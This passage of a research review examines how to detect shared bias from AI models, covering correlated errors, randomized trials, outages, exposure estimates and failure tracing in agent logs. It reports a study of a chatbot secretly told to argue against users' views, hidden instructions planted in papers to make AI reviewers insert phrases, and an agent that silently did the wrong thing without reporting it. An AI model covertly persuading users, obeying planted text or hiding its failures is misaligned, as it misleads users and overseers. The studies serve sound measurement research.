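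Models with less similar answers shared fewer errors on all ten, after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), which accounts for only about 5 percent of the remaining variation, so it is a weak guide to any particular pair. But when five models voted, groups chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

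### How much agreement is too much?

These studies all compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the models were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of this baseline can decide the result. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

A simple baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, independence predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong with probability:

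*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Two models that are each right 70 percent of the time would agree 58 percent of the time if their errors were independent. But suppose half of the questions are easy and each model gets 95 percent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45 percent right. Their overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but they now agree about 70 percent of the time. The extra agreement comes entirely from the differences in difficulty between questions, and it appears even if neither model influences the other and they share no training data.

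When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess agreement in the data that Kim and colleagues used disappeared. For some pairs of models, agreement fell slightly below the baseline.

This does not show that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. When they examined only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably have a lot in common. The excess appeared as they added models from other companies. Forty very similar programs that predict people's incomes also looked independent until Jo and colleagues compared them with programs of other kinds. The firms that all use one model have much the same problem when they accept an 11 percent failure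 rate as normal.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. In the larger of the two datasets, the models still clustered more by developer than by skill in particular subjects, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from shared origins. In the smaller dataset, the models were too alike to tell.

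The same objection applies to the programming studies. Ron and colleagues' baseline treats every test case as equally difficult, so the 429 joint failures partly reflect a hard task, as joint failures did among the programmers in 1986. Nogueira and colleagues tested ordinary and extreme inputs separately, which removes some of the difference in difficulty, but the programs still failed together on both kinds of input.

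Whether to count shared errors on hard cases depends on the purpose. A firm that wants a second model to check the first needs to know how often both will fail, and it will suffer the same loss whether the cause is a hard case or a shared blind spot. An investigator who wants to blame the model has to separate these causes, because other advisers might have made the same mistake on a hard case.

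## Finding a shared bias by comparing exposed and unexposed decisions

Nobody can observe the budget a firm would have set without an AI model, so researchers compare the budget it did set with similar decisions that people made without a model. The comparison fails if those decisions differ in some other way, or if the model influenced them too.

### Assigning decisions at random

The most reliable method is to assign use of the model at random, as METR did with its developers' tasks. A firm could flip a coin before each project, consult the model only if it lands heads, and later compare the two groups' average results. With enough projects, both groups will have about the same share of difficult projects and good managers, so the model's advice will be the only systematic difference between them.

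Some projects must go ahead with no model at all, because comparing two models cannot reveal a bias that both share.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a ban on reviewers' use of AI at a large machine learning conference. The study covered 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to let reviewers use AI for limited purposes, such as understanding the paper and polishing a review. The researchers randomly chose 1,686 of these papers and sent them only to reviewers who were forbidden to use AI. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. Papers under the ban received an average score of 3.31 out of 6, and the others received 3.32.

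With this many papers, the difference in acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. AI might also have helped some papers and hurt just as many others, without changing the averages. Because the trial assigned reviewers to policies and let them choose their own tools, it could not isolate the bias of any one model.

Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of those who had worked under the ban said they had used AI anyway. It is tempting to move such people into the other group, but people who ignore a ban may differ from those who obey it. Researchers therefore usually compare the groups as chance assigned them, then adjust for how much the assignment changed exposure:

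effect of exposure = difference in results / difference in exposure.

For example, if assigning managers to the model lowers their average budget by 2 percent, but only half of them follow its advice, the advice lowered the followers' budgets by 4 percent. This assumes that the assignment affects budgets only through the advice. The estimate would be wrong if, for instance, managers without the model took extra care because they knew someone was comparing them.

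### A covert influence that proved small

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used random assignment to measure an influence that people were not supposed to notice. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

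The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to support changing by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The effect was small partly because people rarely encountered the arguments. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40 percent of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those who heard it was about twice as large, at 0.068.

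That is still far below 0.36, so rarity does not fully explain the difference. Among participants, the third whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many persuasive arguments as the third whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions did not move more. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained conversation.

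The researchers could detect such a small effect partly because they knew which side the chatbot had taken with each person. It argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so much of the change would have cancelled out in a simple average of everyone's opinions. Velez and colleagues instead counted each change as positive if it went in the direction the chatbot had argued. A firm that suspects an unknown bias does not know which direction to count as positive for each decision.

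Managers who ask a model for a budget also differ from people who are persuaded covertly, because they raise the subject themselves. Another test in the same study is closer to their situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The small effect of covert persuasion is therefore weak evidence that biased answers to direct questions would also have little effect.

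### Firms that adopt a model at different times

Most firms choose when to start using a model. Researchers can still compare the change in results at firms that have just adopted it with the change at firms that have not. If the average budget falls from $10 million to $9.7 million among new adopters and rises from $10 million to $10.1 million among the others, the estimated effect is a fall of $400,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

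The method allows for permanent differences between firms, such as size. It assumes that without the model, the adopters' budgets would have changed by the same amount as other firms' budgets. This would be false if firms adopted the model because they expected a bad year and wanted to save money. Checking that the two groups' budgets moved together before adoption helps, but it cannot rule out some other cause that began to affect the adopters' budgets at the same time as the model.

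Firms that adopted the model early can also distort the comparison. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers who suddenly lost access to a language model, points out that early adopters experience a technology's effects for longer. Suppose the model puts a firm's budget 2 percent below its usual level in the first year of use and 6 percent below it in the second, as managers come to rely on the model. If late adopters start a year after early adopters, their budgets fall by 2 points in their first year, while the early adopters' budgets fall by another 4. An analyst who used the early adopters as the comparison group would conclude that the model raised budgets by 2 points.

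Comparing new adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted the model avoids this mistake, but no such firms remain once every firm has adopted it.

The choice of outcome also matters. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and working hours. They ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on either two years after ChatGPT's release, but employers had reorganized tasks and created new ones. Similarly, a firm that checked only its profits for a model's influence could miss a change in how it made decisions.

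Even when every firm already uses the model, a firm can compare its decisions from the weeks just before a switch to a new version with those from the weeks just after. This comparison assumes that nothing else changed on that date. A sudden jump in recommended budgets would be hard to blame on the economy, which usually changes more slowly. But a developer may release the new version gradually, and managers may change their questions when they hear about it.

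A version change also reveals only the difference between the two versions' biases. If the old version recommended budgets 4 percent too low and the new one 3 percent too low, budgets would rise by about 1 percent. If both were 4 percent too low, budgets would not change, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the model was unbiased.

### When the model suddenly disappears

An outage takes the model away from everyone at once, including people who would never have agreed to a trial. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 to study how ChatGPT affects retail investors (members of the public who trade for themselves). The outages overlapped with US trading hours and lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours.

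The study divides each outage into five-minute intervals. It compares each stock's trading in an interval with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This removes lasting differences between stocks and the usual changes in trading over the day. The final sample has about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks.

During ChatGPT outages, the number of retail trades fell by 6.3 percent and their volume by 5.6 percent. Stock prices also moved together less. Within industries, the strongest common pattern in price changes explained 14.1 percent of their variation during outages and 20.8 percent at other times. The market-wide part of price volatility fell by 27.5 percent, and the firm-specific part by 12.1 percent. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes retail investors' beliefs more alike, so that errors that would otherwise cancel out affect the whole market.

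The design assumes that outages happen at otherwise ordinary times. OpenAI's reports gave a cause for 11 of them, such as software bugs and power failures, and none of these causes had an obvious connection to the stock market. Trading still fell when the study excluded outages near major economic announcements. When it tested the day before each outage instead, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

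The evidence that investors became less alike is weaker than the evidence that they traded less. Market-wide news affects thousands of stocks at once, so for market-wide results, the 1.56 million observations amount to little more than 21 outages and the days around them. The study's direct measures of disagreement are based on unusual trading volume, which can have other causes. The researcher also couldn't see who used ChatGPT or what answers they received.

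In an earlier study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) interpreted similar results more favourably. They also found less trading and smaller price swings during outages. They took the smaller swings as a sign that fewer people were trading on good information, and they found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. Their university's accounts of the study differ on how far trading volume fell during the eight outages it covered. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives about 10 percent, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives about 6 percent.

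Both interpretations could be true, because investors could share useful information as well as the same mistakes. An outage removes both at once, so researchers also need evidence that the advice was wrong to find a bias. Xiaoxue He looked for this evidence in price movements after heavy retail selling. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to keep falling for several minutes and then recover within days, as they would if investors had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during outages, although the differences were significant only at the 10 percent level.

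Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages across 30 providers in 2025 and 2026, and used it to study traders who write programs that trade automatically on the Ethereum blockchain, for example when an asset has different prices in two places. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer accounts than normal released new trading programs (95 percent interval 8 to 51 percent fewer). Two days later, the number was again about a third below normal. The same people's other programs showed no clear drop, and trading programs already in use carried on as before.

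An outage therefore stops new advice but doesn't undo the effects of old advice. If a model had put the same mistake into many trading programs, the programs would keep making it while the model was down. People can also retain what they learned from a model. Wu cites a finding by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed.

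Some of the programs make forced sales when a borrower's collateral loses too much value. Wu also found only about a quarter as many of these sales during outages as at the same time on nearby days. Wu left the cause of the drop unresolved, and it may have had nothing to do with AI. Forced sales come in bursts when prices fall, and among the outages with the most complete data, they were already unusually rare in two of the three periods before the outage began.

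The timing of outages can mislead in other ways too. Of the outages with a stated cause in Wu's registry, 19 percent came from overload, which is most likely when many people are using the model. Another 27 percent came from failures at cloud providers, which could disrupt people's work directly. Allowing for cloud failures did not change Wu's main result.

Most outages are too short to affect an annual budget because a board can wait until they end, but a government ban lasts longer. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by comparing Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same company. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign ones. Comparing analysts who cover the same company removes the effect of that company's news,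 but the comparison would exaggerate the ban's effect if foreign analysts issued more forecasts to fill the gap.

### Working out who was exposed

These comparisons require some record of exposure, and often there is none. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated exposure from word use in more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. Words such as "delves" suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers used earlier trends to project how often each word would have appeared in 2024 and measured the excess.

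Let *Q* be the projected share of abstracts that contain at least one of these telltale words, and *P* the actual share. If AI helped to write a share *a* of the abstracts, and a share *h* of those contain a telltale word, then:

*P* = (1 − *a*)*Q* + *ah*, so *P* − *Q* = *a*(*h* − *Q*).

Since *h* − *Q* cannot be more than 1, *a* must be at least *P* − *Q*. For example, if 25 percent of abstracts contain a telltale word and the projection was 12 percent, AI helped write at least 13 percent of all the abstracts. Kobak and colleagues estimated that the share for 2024 was at least 13.5 percent, and as high as 40 percent in some groups of papers.

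The method assumes that writers without AI would have kept to the earlier trend. The estimate will be too high if those writers pick up the new words from what they read, and too low if AI users delete the telltale words. The method also estimates how many abstracts were exposed without identifying which ones. Because it detects help with writing, not with decisions, it would miss a manager who copied a model's budget figure into a memo written without AI help.

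Mistakes about which decisions were exposed make an effect look smaller. Suppose half of a firm's budgets followed the model's advice, which lowered them by 4 percent. A detector flags 80 percent of the exposed budgets and 10 percent of the others. Then 89 percent of the flagged budgets and 18 percent of the unflagged ones were exposed, so the flagged budgets are only 2.8 percent lower than the unflagged ones.

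Measures of exposure differed widely in the peer review trial. The organizers hid instructions in the papers for AI models to insert certain phrases into a review, and these phrases exposed about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban. In the survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. A commercial detector classified about half of a sample of the reviews as at least partly AI-written, although such detectors can mistake human writing for AI text.

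Kim, Deng and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to each policy and compared the scores they gave to the same papers. The difference was almost zero, but the data were compatible with scores up to 0.07 points higher on the six-point scale when AI was allowed. The possible effect of using AI depends on how much more reviewers used it under that policy. In the survey, reported use was 69 percentage points higher. If the same was true of the randomly assigned reviewers, using AI raised scores by at most about 0.1 points. But the detector found a difference of only 13 percentage points between the two groups, which would allow an effect of up to about 0.55 points.

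### Did forecasters absorb the models' errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for a shared bias in public forecasts without knowing which forecasters had used AI. The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had already been resolved. The error in each forecast was the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

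The three models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but removing the 154 questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that asking all three is barely better than asking one.

The correlation exaggerates how much bias the models share, because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Suppose each event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and two forecasters' estimates vary independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's errors, while the forecaster's own variation contributes only 0.01. The two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, although the forecasters share no bias. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among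 human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on different questions. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20, *p* = 0.007). But they would also do this if both were simply getting closer to the truth, so Spiro estimated the two effects together:

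change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − old forecast).

Suppose the community had given an event a 40 percent chance, the models gave it 60 percent, and it later happened. The equation predicts that the community's forecast would rise by about 2.6 points. The outcome term adds 3.7 points, the model term adds 0.5, and the constant subtracts 1.5. The coefficient on the model term, 0.023, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36).

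The forecasters may have been affected despite this null result. The 95 percent interval for the models' coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models could have influenced the forecasters more than the truth is estimated to have done. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only about 23 percent of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise this to 80 percent, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300.

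The timing also made an effect hard to find, because the later forecasts could date from as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people used it regularly. None of the three models Spiro tested existed yet, so forecasters could only have consulted older models, which may have made different errors. Metaculus publishes a weighted median, which may hardly move if a minority of forecasters copy an AI model. Its users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason not to copy them.

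All three models are now old. Newer ones may make different errors, and many more people consult them, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI influences forecasts today.

Finally, Spiro tested whether people's errors had come to resemble the models' across five subjects, such as technology and health. The resemblance was strong before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87) and disappeared afterwards (−0.28). With only five subjects, this change could easily be due to chance. But the earlier resemblance could not have come from people using ChatGPT, and Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. So an investigator who finds a firm and a model making the same mistakes needs to check whether the firm made them before it used the model.

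### When the comparison group is affected too

All of these designs can fail if one firm's use of the model changes the results of firms that do not use it. Statisticians call this interference, and it is likely whenever firms compete for customers or copy each other's decisions.

Suppose ten firms in a town each sell 100 units a year. The model's low budgets leave a firm with enough capacity to sell only 96. If five firms chosen at random use the model, 20 customers have to go elsewhere, and the other five firms sell 104 units each. Alternatively, suppose customers do not switch, but the five firms without the model copy half of the cut in capacity and sell 98 units each:

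| Situation | Sales with the model | Sales without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm uses the model | – | 100 | – |
| Half use it, and customers switch | 96 | 104 | −8 |
| Half use it, and rivals copy them | 96 | 98 | −2 |
| Every firm uses the model | 96 | – | – |

If all ten firms adopted the model, each would sell four units fewer than if none had. But the comparison within the town shows a loss of eight units when customers switch and two when rivals copy. When customers switch, the town's total sales don't fall until so many firms have adopted the model that the others can't make up the lost sales. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample prevents these errors.

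Competition for a fixed number of places has a similar effect. If a conference accepts a set number of papers and AI makes reviewers more generous, papers reviewed with AI will take places from papers reviewed without it. The trial would show that AI raised a paper's chance of acceptance, but if every reviewer used it, the acceptance rate would not change.

Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the model to whole groups of firms. If every firm in some towns uses the model and no firm in other towns does, the comparison is between 96 and 100. Researchers can also measure how much the firms without the model gain or lose by adding towns where half the firms use it. The towns must be far enough apart that customers and managers in one do not respond to what happens in another.

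Assigning firms by town requires more data than assigning them individually, because firms in the same town share local conditions. If each town has ten firms and the results of any two firms in the same town have a correlation of 0.2, the researchers need a sample 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. A comparison that needed 15,000 projects on each side would need 42,000.

If there is only one market, researchers can randomly assign weeks instead, so that every firm uses the model in some weeks and none does in others. An outage is an unplanned version of this, so it can reveal a change in how the whole market moves.

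Switching by week works only if the effects end quickly. Suppose each firm loses four sales in a week when it uses the model, and two more the following week if it has stopped using the model. About half of the weeks without the model follow a week with it, so firms lose an average of one sale in weeks without it. The measured effect is then three sales instead of four. Leaving a gap after each switch fixes this for decisions with short-lived effects, such as refund offers, but a factory built on one year's budget affects sales for many years.

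## Tracing a failure through the logs of AI agents

Comparing many firms can show that a model lowered budgets on average, but not which budget caused one firm's trouble. The cause of a single failure is easier to trace in a team of AI agents, which are language models that each have a role, instructions and tools. One agent might plan, another browse the web and a third write code. The software logs their messages and actions in order, so nobody has to rely on memory, and engineers can often run the task again.

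### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined what an investigator should look for in such a log. Let *Z* be 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take the action of agent *i* at step *t*, replace it with a correct one, leave every earlier step alone and let the later steps adjust. The mistake is decisive if:

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0.

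This is the but-for test applied to the steps of a single task. If several mistakes pass it, the earliest one is the decisive error.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents asked to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team gave that as its answer. The misreading is the decisive error, because the final answer only repeats it.

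Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the logs of 184 failed tasks to test whether software could find such errors. An algorithm had assembled a separate team of agents for each of 126 tasks, and those logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

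### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues first tried three simple methods, mainly with the model GPT-4o. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this within that half until one step is left.

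The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model did not know the right answer to the original task:

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-crafted team: agent | Hand-crafted team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

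On the generated teams, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing would.

The step that caused a failure is harder to find in a long log. A model that reads step by step has to judge every earlier harmless step correctly before it reaches the decisive one. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless steps, it has a 28 percent chance of getting past 25 of them. Binary search through 64 steps takes six decisions, and if each is right 80 percent of the time, all six are right 26 percent of the time. Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems, but the model then has to pick one step out of dozens.

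The early scores also understated what the model could do. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in each log and gave GPT-4o the guidance that the human experts had followed. When the model was given the whole log at once and the right answer to the task, these changes raised its accuracy in naming the step at fault from 6 to 24 percent on logs from the hand-crafted team.

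### Following the error forward

A wrong statement late in a log may be a new mistake or a copy of an old one. EMFA, a method that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tries to tell these apart in five stages:

1. It works out from the task what a successful answer would need, then finds the step where the failure becomes visible. This is usually the final answer, or the last step if the team never gave one.
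2. It reconstructs which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It follows these links back from the visible failure to collect the steps that fed into it. Then it goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt without getting anywhere.
4. It selects up to two suspects from the spreading errors and up to two from the loops.
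5. For each suspect, a model judges whether a small repair at that step would have rescued the task. If several repairs seem sufficient, EMFA favours the step that introduced the error over steps that passed it on.

In the birthplace example, the second stage would link the program's output to the misreading and the misreading to the final answer. Tracing forward again should then show that the output was correct and that the misreading introduced the error.

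EMFA was not given the correct answers to the tasks. It named the right agent in 74 percent of the hand-crafted logs and the right step in 33 percent. In the logs from generated teams, it named the right agent in 67 percent and the right step in 50 percent. The previous best method found the right step in 29 percent of the hand-crafted logs, so EMFA's improvement on that measure is about two logs out of 58.

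Liao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the suspects from spreading errors, accuracy in naming the step fell to 2 percent on the hand-crafted team and 13 percent on the generated ones. Without the suspects from loops, it fell only to 31 percent on the hand-crafted team, but from 50 to 33 percent on the generated ones.

### Have newer methods done better?

Guo and colleagues' BLADE method examines the points where one agent uses another's work. It checks whether the receiving agent understood its source, repeated an existing error or repaired one. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and selects earlier steps that handed over work or share its distinctive numbers, names or phrases. A model then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline.

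| Source | Model that read the logs | Knew the right answers? | Generated teams: step | Hand-crafted team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | No | 54.0 | 31.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 54.8 | 29.3 |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4 | 32.8 |

By November 2026, the newest methods found the labelled step in about half of the short logs and a third of the longer ones. The task remained hard even with a much newer model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 3 percent of the hand-crafted logs when it simply read each one all at once, and in 36 percent when used with an older method called RAFFLES.

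Failures are even harder to trace in longer logs. Luo and colleagues also tested 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps. Their method found the exact step in at most 24 percent of them and came within five steps in at most 36 percent.

Scores are much higher on artificial failures. BLADE found the right step in 81 percent of 811 Magentic-One logs into which researchers had each inserted one error. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. In 636 of the logs, a separate progress record revealed the inserted step, so Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing.

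### What fuller records add

Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not everything it received. If an agent does something foolish, the log may not show whether it was given bad instructions. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that developers could not reliably trace at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from such logs.

Researchers collected 220 new failures from three agent systems and recorded the agents' inputs, outputs, instructions and tools. With the full records, their best method for reading logs identified the agent responsible for the failure 66 percent of the time and the step responsible 30 percent of the time. Without the inputs and details of the system's design, these figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Board minutes that record a decision, but not what the board asked the model or what the model answered, would leave out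 similar information.

Chen and colleagues also gave an investigating agent with complete records a working copy of the system, so it could rerun a task from a suspect step. This raised its accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30 to 33 percent, a much smaller gain than the inputs and design information had brought.

### One culprit or several

Which step to blame for a failure depends partly on the rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10, and a second agent that checks facts lets it through at step 12. Under the Who&When rule, the decisive error is at step 10, because correcting it would rescue the task. Chen and colleagues use a rule that places the failure at step 12, because the checker could still have caught the mistake until then. A firm has to make the same choice when a model gives bad advice and the manager responsible for reviewing it approves it.

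Experts can disagree even when they apply the same rule. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When failures and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with possible mistakes. In five, the fault lay between two agents. For example, one coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones, so some of the tracers' apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels.

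*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that a tracer should return a set of plausible explanations, since several can be valid at once.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) also allow for several faulty agents, defining the correct answer as a list of them, each with its faulty steps and types of error. They trained a small model, ASCon, on thousands of labelled logs. On logs that could contain several faulty agents, it scored 86 out of 100 for finding them, on a measure that penalizes both missing faulty agents and flagging sound ones. It scored only 32 when it also had to match each agent with the right type of error.

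To test whether ASCon could locate steps, Jiang and colleagues went back to asking for one agent and one step. ASCon got 81 percent of agents and 63 percent of steps right on new logs from the collection it had trained on, but only 46 and 20 percent on Who&When, which it had never seen. A tracer that works well on one company's agents may therefore do badly on another's. Giving ASCon's guesses to the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro as hints still raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22 to 43 percent.

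### Running the repair instead of imagining it

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but EMFA only has a model predict this. BLADE and CoLFA do not run the repair either, and the Who&When experts relied on judgment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the agents continue.

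Ma and colleagues similarly edited the coordinating agent's plan or its instructions at a suspect step, then reran the task from there. With Magentic-One, this fixed 18 percent of failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28 percent on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 percent of their hypotheses about what had gone wrong. Several different edits could sometimes fix the same task, which is another reason to doubt that each failure has a single cause.

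A rescued task can also be luck, because agents make partly random choices and may succeed on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this luck with a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the original action.

They run each version five times. If the task succeeds four times with the new action and once with the original, the repair scores 60 percentage points.

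Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to repair 62 failures in a simulated online shop by changing one action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51 points, but its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. A successful repair does not necessarily show where the trouble began, because changing a later action can sometimes still save the task.

Replaying a run from a saved state can mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers.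 Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The mismatch never changed the final grade in this test, but an investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have missed it.

### From many failures to one model

An agent in these studies is a role, so tracing a failure to one agent does not identify a faulty model. Every agent in Who&When's generated teams ran on GPT-4o, and a bias in that model could have affected the planner, the programmer and the checker. Correcting the planner's step would fix one task but would not show whether the same bias had damaged others.

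A small bias will also seldom be the decisive error. Suppose a model sets budgets too low, which raises the share of projects that fail from 10 to 11 percent and never saves a project that would otherwise have failed. The low budgets are then decisive in about one failure in 11, and an investigator who correctly traced the other ten would blame something else.

Grouping many traced failures by model could reveal the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found their three methods more useful in aggregate than case by case. All three correctly identified the browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in the hand-crafted logs, although they usually picked the wrong step. Investigators could count failures by model instead of by role in the same way.

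For instance, suppose underestimates are the decisive error in 30 percent of failures with model X and 20 percent with model Y. With perfect tracing, an investigator would need about 290 failures from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose the tracer is right only half the time, and 10 percent of its wrong answers for each model attribute the failure to an underestimate. The observed shares become 20 and 15 percent, and the investigator needs about 900 failures from each model.

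The investigator also needs to count the successes. If model X fails on 10 percent of its tasks and model Y on 20 percent, and low estimates cause 30 percent of X's failures and 20 percent of Y's, then X looks worse when only failures are examined. But low estimates ruin 3 percent of all X's tasks, compared with 4 percent of Y's. This comparison assumes that both models did similar tasks.

A tracer's errors may also differ between the two models. EMFA used GPT-4o to judge logs that GPT-4o agents had produced. If the model's own estimates are too low, it may not flag a low estimate in the log. A different model would probably miss only some of the same errors.

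Rerunning tasks would allow a more direct test. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that repeats a task from a chosen step and measures how the outcomes change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it can also replace the policy that chooses the action, and that its developer has validated it only on two synthetic examples. An engineer could use this kind of replay to rerun hundreds of failed tasks with another model handling the same step in each. If failures were much rarer than in reruns with the original model, that would be good evidence against the original model. If the failure rate stayed the same, both models might still share the bias.

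### A team that improved without tracing anything

Tracing may be unnecessary if a team can improve from its overall results. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a team in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. After each task, the training method turned the team's result into one score and applied it to everything every agent had written. It used no difference rewards or other estimates of each agent's contribution.

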